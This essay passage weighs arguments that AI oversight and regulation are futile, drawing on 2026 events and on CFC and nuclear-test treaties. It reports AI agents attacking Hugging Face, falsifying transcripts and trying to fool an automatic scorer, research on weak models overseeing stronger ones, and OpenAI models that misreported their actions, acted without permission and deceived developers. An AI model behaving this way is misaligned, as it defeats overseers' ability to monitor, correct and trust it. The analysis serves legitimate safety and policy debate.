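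Green also wants to keep oversight. He proposes that agencies justify in writing why they need an algorithm, show evidence that any planned human review works, and win public approval before using the algorithm. He also complains that a nominal reviewer makes people feel safe about a bad tool and takes the blame when it fails. This is a perversity argument against human review as governments practise it, and a reason to replace that review with something stricter.

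Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes some of this research into account. It requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is unlikely to be enough, since Green reports that the bias persists after training and instructions to check the machine.

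The EU AI Act generally requires two people to separately confirm any match made by a remote identification system, such as one that recognizes faces. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9 percent. But two people looking at the same match, which the system rates as highly likely, may well make the same mistake, and then the second review adds little.

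### Reviewing 1,200 agents

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a much harder test of human review. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long.

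Nobody could read all the material in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of reports, with errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the analysts had lied to them. The agents under study had also falsified small entries in at least 7 percent of the transcripts.

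Wijk and colleagues still found out a great deal. They checked their coverage by tracing a random sample of messages back to the transcripts, and estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity on the agents' message board. They identified what most of the agents were trying to do and corrected their report when better data arrived. A government could also provide far more than three people and six days. But the investigators were reconstructing events after the damage, and their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards could have prevented the attack.

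One response is to stop asking people to check every action. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes, as an opinion, that people approve the short list of decisions and requirements that software must satisfy, and that machines check each change against it. This is sensible because a person can often judge what a program should do without following every line. The approach works only if the AI cannot tamper with the automatic check, and the agents in July spent much of their effort trying to fool an automatic scorer.

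### Weaker AI overseeing stronger AI

Many researchers hope that trusted AI systems can do the supervising that people cannot. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well this works when the supervisor is the weaker system. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the opponent's score in a game is higher by G points, the overseer's chance of winning is

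1 / (1 + 10^(G/400)).

An overseer has a 50 percent chance of winning when the two sides' scores are equal, and about a 9 percent chance when it trails by 400 points. General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues also estimated how quickly each side's score rose as models' general ability increased.

They then studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step must succeed. Suppose overseers have a built-in advantage of 400 points against equally capable opponents, and ability adds equally to both sides' scores. Supervising a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 50 percent of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76 percent of the time each, or 58 percent together. Without the built-in advantage,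 one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps together only 6 percent, so adding intermediate supervisors makes success less likely.

For the four games they actually studied, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of steps:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success across a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two stronger models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
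| Mafia | Find one hidden enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks best, but it is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing at random. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

The percentages are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues observed single games between pairs of models, fitted trends to the results, and calculated what would happen if those trends continued through several rounds of supervision. They also instructed the models to deceive, which may not resemble deception that a model develops by itself. In the escape game, another language model decided what happened, and it introduced the same character, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12 percent of the transcripts. A low score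 in that game is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a real laboratory.

The differences between the games may be more useful than the scores. In the debate and escape games, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did hardly any better. In the coding game, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did, but mainly because they wrote more programs that worked. The flaws in their programs were no harder to spot. The design of a task can therefore favour the overseer, which would be impossible if the gap in ability alone decided the outcome.

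### Capabilities that are harder to measure

An overseer also needs to know what a system can do. METR measures this with time horizons, meaning how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months by November. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

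At this rate of progress, tests soon become too easy to measure what AI can do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Paying skilled people to attempt tasks that last for days is expensive, and fewer attempts make a task's difficulty less certain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift of that size equals a little over four months of progress at the current rate.

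The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much important work also has no answer that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So for now, people cannot simply leave the design of tests to the systems they are testing.

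Secrecy causes some of the difficulty too. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of what METR had found most informative from the published version. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders could not check the reasoning. A law could change that, though it could not make week-long tasks quick to test.

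Only the halting argument is proved, and it rules out a perfect checker for every possible program. Studies have measured serious weaknesses in human reviewers, and METR has documented how hard it has become to test and investigate current systems. The claim that all oversight must fail once AI far exceeds human ability is an extrapolation from these results. It may be true, but anyone who believes it has a reason to stop such systems from being built, and preventing their construction is a form of oversight.

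## The claim that partial measures are useless or come too late

Doom-leaning writers who want to stop anyone from building such systems often call weaker rules pointless. They may mean any of three things:

- Only a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI would be enough.
- No government will agree to such a halt.
- It is already too late for any measure to work.

A futility argument requires that no measure would make any difference, and only the belief that it is too late implies this. Someone who thinks that only a halt would be enough can still believe that weaker rules reduce the risk a little, and someone who doubts that governments will adopt a halt can still believe that one would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and probably the best-known doom-leaning writer, has come close to holding all three views, yet he has kept campaigning.

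### Counting survival in bits

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "death with dignity". The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but he was serious about the pessimism. He thought nobody had a workable plan for alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Even if two leading laboratories stopped after a warning, he expected a third to destroy the world about a year later.

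He did not tell his readers to give up. The post includes questions from an imaginary reader, who asks at one point whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. Yudkowsky dismisses the idea because giving up would not improve humanity's odds. He proposed that people judge their work by how much it raises the logarithm of those odds. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and

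gain in bits = log₂(new odds / old odds).

A gain of one bit doubles the odds. Moving from a 1 percent chance of survival to 2 percent raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, a gain of 1.01 bits. Moving from 50 percent to about 67 percent raises them from 1:1 to 2:1, a gain of one bit. The two gains are almost equal in bits, but the second adds about 17 times as much probability.

Measuring the chance of survival in bits may encourage someone who finds a gain of one percentage point disheartening, but the case for continuing does not depend on it. In a world of eight billion people, raising that chance by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The post is not a futility argument under either measure, because it assumes that the chance of survival is above zero and that people can change it.

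Counting in bits can also mislead. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the situation is grim, with survival at 1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is hopeful, with survival at 50 percent. A project that doubles the odds of survival only in the grim case gains 0.9 bits on average but adds only 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. A project that doubles the odds only in the hopeful case gains 0.1 bits but adds 1.7 percentage points. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second project, even though it gains far fewer bits on average.

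Yudkowsky would probably distrust that calculation. He warned against planning for a convenient world, because people who start doing so tend to add another hopeful assumption each time they get bad news. A plan that depends on five independent assumptions, each 30 percent likely to be true, has about a 0.2 percent chance of working. This is good advice about long chains of assumptions, but it doesn't justify ignoring a single, plainly stated uncertainty.

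In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish was willing to assume that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. He still found the slogan of dying with dignity "demotivating and depressing". He proposed "playing to your outs" instead, a term from card games that means playing for the few cards that could still win.

### From a six-month pause to a treaty

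Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter "would be better than no moratorium", but he refused to sign because, in his view, the letter asked for too little. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more, and that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

He called instead for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that refused to take part. In notes added over the next two days, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt this and expected everyone to die. But he thought a coalition of nuclear powers could still do it, even without Russia.

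A person can consistently demand something they don't expect to get, if the stakes are high enough. Suppose a campaign has a one in a thousand chance of producing a halt, and a halt would cut the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points. The campaign then saves four million lives on average. But this kind of arithmetic can justify almost any campaign, and it leaves out the harm a halt might do. That harm could be very large, since Yudkowsky accepted some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt he proposed.

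MIRI also changed its own work, writing in a 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then argued for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement to the book, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, distinguishes laws that would be easier to pass now from proposals that would address the core of the problem. It describes the easier laws as "less directly useful", but also as stepping stones to more ambitious ones.

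MIRI's most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main limits. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost very roughly $500,000, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach the banned amount. Because more efficient training methods could shorten that time, the agreement would also restrict research into them.

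MIRI does not expect governments to adopt this agreement immediately. It considers partial measures insufficient but relies on them as steps toward the agreement. In the path it suggests, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would track the chips on its own territory. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would wait until after these steps to negotiate limits on training, test ways of checking them, and write them into a treaty. The hotline that the White House moved to set up in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

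MIRI answers the objection that states lack the political will by saying that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't". A crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could change what governments will accept. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls a treaty impossible, but it focuses on policies that eventually passed, and many unpopular policies stay unpopular.

### When insufficient means worthless

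The step from "not enough" to "no use" needs a second premise:

1. A partial measure will not make AI safe enough.
2. A measure that does not make AI safe enough has no value.
3. So partial measures have no value.

The second premise would be true if safety required reaching a threshold that the measure was certain to miss. Suppose safe superintelligence needs exactly 30 years of research, and someone will build an unsafe one in five years. A six-month pause would achieve nothing, because the research would still be more than 24 years short.

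But nobody knows how much research is needed. If it is equally likely to take anywhere from zero to 30 years, the same pause raises the chance of finishing in time from 16.7 to 18.3 percent, or about a sixth of a bit by Yudkowsky's measure. The gain depends on researchers using the time well, which Amodei doubted they could have done in 2023. It also shrinks if the research will probably take more than 30 years, as Yudkowsky seems to think. A short pause is worthless only to someone nearly certain that the research will take much longer than the time available.

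Measures can also add up. If testing rules, better security and incident reporting each removed 20 percent of the risk that remained, together they would remove almost half of it. Other measures work only in combination. A halt might need American rules, Chinese rules and a reliable way to check both, and American rules alone might achieve nothing. But if the other two parts each had an independent 50 percent chance of following, passing the American rules would raise the chance of a working halt from zero to 25 percent.

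A more serious worry is that a weak law could take the place of a strong one. Campaigners have limited time, and a public that feels protected may stop asking for more. Let d be the law's direct reduction in risk, H the reduction that a halt would bring, and h the law's effect on the chance of getting a halt. The law's total effect is

d + h × H.

Suppose the law cuts the risk by 1 percentage point and a halt would cut it by 40. If the law also makes a halt 2.5 percentage points less likely, the two effects cancel out, and any larger drop means the law does harm. If it makes a halt 2.5 points more likely, its value doubles. People who fear false comfort think the law would make a halt less likely, while MIRI assumes the opposite when it talks of stepping stones. Neither side has measured the effect. The fear of false comfort is really a perversity argument, because a law that made a halt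 sufficiently less likely would increase the risk.

Whether a measure comes too late depends on when it takes effect and when it is needed. Suppose a law needs three years to pass and take effect, and a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that people will lose control of AI before then. The law could still help in the other 40 percent of cases. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that he did not expect to see enough regulation in time. That is a reason to prefer measures that can start quickly.

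Some measures are already too late, such as trying to keep the abilities of published open-weight models away from criminals. But the systems that MIRI most wants to prevent do not exist yet, so a ban on building them could still come in time.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission. Zeff also reported that it sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest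 model over security concerns*.

This was self-restraint rather than full oversight, since OpenAI ran the tests, chose the pass mark and could have ignored the result. Doom-leaning critics would consider it one of the weakest safeguards available. But its effect is unusually easy to see because OpenAI had already planned the release. Without the tests, the public would very likely have had the model in October.

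The decision kept this model away from users but did much less to slow OpenAI down. The company said it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cancelling a release also doesn't directly address dangers inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were taking part in an internal evaluation. OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models a week earlier, which was more relevant to that problem, but it alone would decide when to resume.

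GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor already on sale, also had some of these faults. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that AISI had just published tests of it. In simulations, it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had, and it invented fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in the real world.

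Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but calls it "negligent and naive" to leave such choices to any private company. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and companies further behind had a strong incentive to release their own models quickly. The replacement argument applies only partly here, because a rival can supply an equally capable model that is more honest. So r could be close to 1 for the capability OpenAI withheld and much lower for the deception.

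The episode also provides a little evidence about false comfort. Jackson used the decision to argue that governments should assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, rather than concluding that the companies had the problem under control. Other people may well have felt reassured, and we can't tell from one journalist's reaction which response was more common.

### Whether to leave the AI companies

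Several researchers had already decided that they could do more good outside the leading companies. Benton (2026), who was moving to METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

On 9 September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned over the risk of human extinction. Coxon told TIME that a kind of fatalism kept others in their jobs. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. This is the impression of someone who had just left, and not all of his former colleagues were silent or fatalistic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*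 that key employees who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, when the heads of several companies also called for a slowdown.

Bengio went further on 8 October and asked everyone who truly prioritises safety to leave the frontier developers. He argued that the developers' safety teams "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race" and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the reasons the companies give for racing, which are that China must not get there first and that each company believes it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks nobody is prepared to build it safely. But he did not condemn people who stay, and accepted that they have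 far more information and resources than outsiders.

Whether one researcher should leave depends a good deal on who would replace her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she prevents 10 units of harm a year inside a company, that her replacement would prevent 8, and that she could prevent 5 at an outside organisation. If she left, she would give up 2 units and gain 5. If the company left her post empty, she would give up 10 to gain 5. Bengio's point about conflicting aims also matters, because she may prevent much less harm inside than she thinks if the company puts shipping the next model first whenever safety work gets in the way.

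Advice to leave may be right for one safety researcher but wrong for all of them at once. A company can replace one researcher, but it would struggle to replace all of them, and there might be nobody left to run tests like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns about that model, only ten days before Bengio's letter. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that insiders can't achieve anything. On the other hand, a mass departure might slow a company or persuade a government to step in, and no frontier developer has ever lost its whole safety staff.

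Bengio's letter was also a recruitment notice. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that groups like his lack "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Readers should allow for his interest in hiring, as they should for Mechanize's, but it doesn't refute the argument in either case.

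Despite his doubts about regulation, Bengio did not give up on governments. He had lost confidence that the companies would restrain themselves and wanted someone else to do it. In September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he urged the Council's members to act and said that humanity had managed catastrophic risks before. In October, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that he had joined an open letter calling for such a regulator and for AI breaches to be made public.

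A later protest, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, targeted only Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

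The statement does not contain a futility argument. Its signers could hardly agree on one, because they include both Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a computing company. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies Verdon with the accelerationist movement. The signers all distrust Anthropic's reputation for safety. Soares may see that reputation as false comfort, while an accelerationist may worry more that Anthropic will use it to win rules that hurt competitors.

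Anthropic had already argued in February, as its main defence, that pausing would leave the field to less careful developers. That might justify staying near the frontier, but it does not justify every step towards self-improving AI. It also does not address the charge about pledges, since a company that weakens its promises whenever they become hard to keep gives outsiders little reason to believe it is more careful than its rivals.

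### Defeatism about law and treaties

Some people who worry about AI have given up on both AI companies and the law. They believe that no country can regulate AI, that treaties are impossible, and that only voluntary standards remain. One critic replies that people who hold this view are usually not lawyers and tend to treat the United States as the only country that matters. The critic points out that the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have passed laws on AI within about three years.

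These examples refute the claim that no country can regulate AI. China's laws especially weaken the American argument that competition with China makes regulation impossible. But passing a law doesn't necessarily reduce a risk. The critic admits that the international consensus covers only a minimum, such as transparency, fairness and the ability to explain a system's decisions. None of these requirements would stop a company from training a dangerous model in private. The list also leaves out the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Other countries can set conditions for selling AI to their own citizens, but they can't halt development worldwide without American consent.

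The critic's other main example is nuclear weapons. Rival states agreed on nuclear treaties at the height of the Cold War, so the critic thinks today's disagreements are much easier to overcome. The example does show that hostile governments can limit a dangerous technology when both fear it, but a halt to AI faces other obstacles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a halt to AI would require the leading countries to stop developing something that earns their companies a great deal of money. Inspectors would also find computing harder to check than uranium.

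Nuclear history supports partial measures better than it supports a quick halt. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic weapons under international control, and Bengio recalls in his letter that the plan failed within a year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was much less ambitious, came into force in 1970. If AI diplomacy took as long, a failed proposal in 2026 would be followed by a treaty in 2050. Supporters of a halt therefore need either much faster diplomacy or weaker agreements that give them more time to negotiate one.

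## Regulations that were called futile and worked

People made similar arguments about many earlier regulations. Critics thought limits on ozone-destroying chemicals would fail because other countries would keep making them, that a ban on nuclear tests would fail because violators could hide the explosions, and that nobody could enforce national laws on the internet. In each case the regulations achieved something, though often less than their supporters wanted.

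These five cases were chosen because the regulations had some effect, so they can't show how often predictions of futility are wrong. The list would look the same whether critics had misjudged five regulations out of ten or five out of five hundred. The cases are better evidence of how a plausible futility argument can go wrong.

### CFCs and the countries that kept making them

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States soon banned most CFC spray cans, but Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem* noted at the time that few other countries had followed.

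Industry used this to oppose further national limits. McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), a transcript from the McDonald's libel trial in London, includes a 1987 trade-press report on the position of American CFC suppliers and users, who insisted that the ban had killed American jobs but "did little to reduce worldwide CFC emission levels". DuPont, the largest producer, argued in a position statement that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective".

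The complaint about spray cans is mistaken in the same way as the one about a single nation's greenhouse-gas cuts. Resources reported that the ban had slowed the growth of emissions, so the ban was too small rather than futile. DuPont's statement was more reasonable, and the company acted on it constructively by supporting an international agreement.

Governments concluded that agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987 and committed to halving CFC production within about ten years. They still had to deal with countries that did not join. A White House paper in the Reagan Library (1987) shows that, before the negotiations ended, officials were discussing how to keep members from being at a "competitive disadvantage vis-a-vis non-parties."

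The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, because a country can escape any penalty for breaking the rules by never joining. The Montreal Protocol enforced participation by requiring its members to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop importing products such as refrigerators that contained them. A factory could therefore no longer move to a country outside the treaty and sell its CFCs back to the members.

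The trade restrictions also changed the calculation for a country deciding whether to join. Suppose that joining costs it C after counting its own benefit from a healthier ozone layer, and that staying out costs it t in lost trade for each of the n countries already inside. Joining pays when

n × t > C.

Suppose joining the treaty would cost a country $30 million, and staying out would cost it $2 million in trade for each member (both figures are invented). When the treaty has ten members, the country stays out because it would lose only $20 million in trade. When there are 20 members, it would lose $40 million, so it joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the next country. Membership grows by itself beyond the tipping point of 15 members. This is an assurance game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. The treaty encouraged countries to pass the tipping point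 by taking effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

A trade threat works only if other countries believe it. Barrett warns that restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might not be credible or legitimate, since members would also hurt themselves by cutting off trade in ordinary goods. The threat to restrict trade in CFCs was easier to believe because shutting out foreign CFCs protected members' own companies from competitors who ignored the rules. Rich members also agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of switching from CFCs, and developing countries had an extra ten years to switch.

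Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of CFCs has almost ended. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040. The first version of the treaty would have let chlorine in the atmosphere keep rising for decades, even if everyone had complied. Governments strengthened it repeatedly, so anyone who had judged it by its 1987 limits would have given up too early. Enforcement was also imperfect. After 2012, factories in eastern China secretly produced large amounts of a banned CFC until scientists noticed it in the air and the authorities cracked down.

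Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives a reason for caution about copying this success: ozone loss lent itself to a mainly technological solution. DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes, whereas AI companies have no replacement product ready to sell. An AI treaty could copy the trade restrictions by denying advanced chips to non-members, but the threat would work only against countries that could not make such chips themselves.

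### Kennedy's forecast of 25 nuclear powers

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy's forecast was a warning, which is close to the opposite of a futility argument, though people sometimes cite it as proof that experts once thought the spread of nuclear weapons was unstoppable. He expected the spread "unless we are successful", and he was explaining why he kept trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. The forecast did not come true, but governments then did a great deal to prevent the spread, so nobody can say whether the forecast was wrong when he made it.

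The Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is disputed. Under the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. Nearly all of them have kept that promise. Sceptics reply that countries with no wish for a bomb were the most willing to sign, so the members' good record might be due to who joined rather than to the treaty itself. Three of today's nine nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

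The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). After adjusting statistically for the kinds of country that tend to join, they still found that membership made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is useful evidence, but no statistical adjustment can fully capture a government's private intentions when it signs a treaty.

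Other causes also mattered. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to abandon secret weapons work. Building a bomb is also difficult and expensive. The treaty probably made some of this pressure easier to apply, because inspections could reveal a suspicious programme and a broken promise gave other governments grounds to object. But Iraq ran a large secret programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

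Control of nuclear weapons was therefore a partial success. Five more countries have them than in 1963, and the treaty cannot be credited with the whole difference between nine and 25. But the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that every country able to build a decisive weapon will do so, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built.

### Hiding nuclear tests underground

The argument about nuclear tests was over verification. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts, known as the Geneva system. They thought it could detect and identify most explosions of 5 kilotons or more (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons). Edward Teller, a physicist who helped create the hydrogen bomb, objected that nobody had considered deliberate cheating, and wrote that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger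 has a great advantage".

The next year the physicist Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military, explained how a country might hide an underground test. An underground explosion normally crushes and melts the surrounding rock, sending out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the blast would mostly raise the pressure of the gas inside, and the rock would spring back without breaking. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. In *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960), he wrote that engineers could build a cavity for a 100-kiloton explosion and that the signal "would not even be detected by the Geneva system".

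Latter had experimental evidence for the principle from a series of tests called Cowboy, in which researchers set off charges of up to 2,000 pounds of ordinary explosive in two spherical salt cavities, 12 and 30 feet across. When the cavity was large enough, the signal was about 120 times weaker than the signal from the same charge packed tightly in salt. Latter attributed the rest of his factor of 300 to the difference between salt and the Nevada rock in which the United States had tested its bombs. He also found that the effect weakened only gradually as the cavity got smaller, and concluded that a cheat could hide a 20-kiloton explosion in an existing cavity meant for one or two kilotons.

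A government panel that included Latter was more careful. In *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (March 1959), it concluded that a cavity could weaken the signal by "a factor of ten or more", and that only experiments, probably including nuclear ones, could show how much more. The panel estimated that a cavity for an explosion of about seven kilotons would cost $4 million to $7 million and take six months to a year to dig.

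Other estimates also made a test ban look hopeless. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a 5-kiloton explosion. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the true number was about zero.

Part of the error came from converting the size of a seismic signal into the size of a bomb. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests that produced a magnitude of 4.75 or more, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, seismologists later found that

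magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(kilotons),

so a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to only about 2.5 kilotons there. The proposed limit would have been eight times stricter for Soviet tests at that site than the experts believed.

Seismologists also found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. In 1958 they relied on whether the ground first moved up or down, but background noise often makes this impossible to read. During the 1960s they learned to compare waves that travel through the Earth with waves that travel along its surface. When the waves through the Earth are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are about six times as large as an explosion's. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva system.

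By then it was too late for the original negotiations. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. This was partly because of doubts about detection, but the two sides also disagreed about how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept each year, and a full ban lacked support in Congress. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to restrain weapons development, because the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

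Latter was right about the physics but greatly overestimated how easily a cheat could use it. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reviews the few nuclear explosions that have tested the idea. In 1966 the United States set off a 0.38-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 72. Ten years later the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a 74-metre-wide cavity that could fully muffle only about 4. This overloaded cavity weakened the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15, less than Latter had expected, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion.

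A cheat would also have to make the cavity without anyone noticing. Fully muffling a 5-kiloton explosion in salt takes a spherical cavity about 73 metres across, at a depth of about 900 metres. The cheapest method is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times the cavity's volume in fresh water, or roughly 1.4 million cubic metres. The council judged that secret tests of 1 to 10 kilotons by this method were not credible for the countries that worried the United States.

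A complete ban on nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot take effect until nine more countries ratify it. Its monitoring network is already operating and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to the CTBTO (2026), which runs it. The network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, but very small tests are still hard to rule out.

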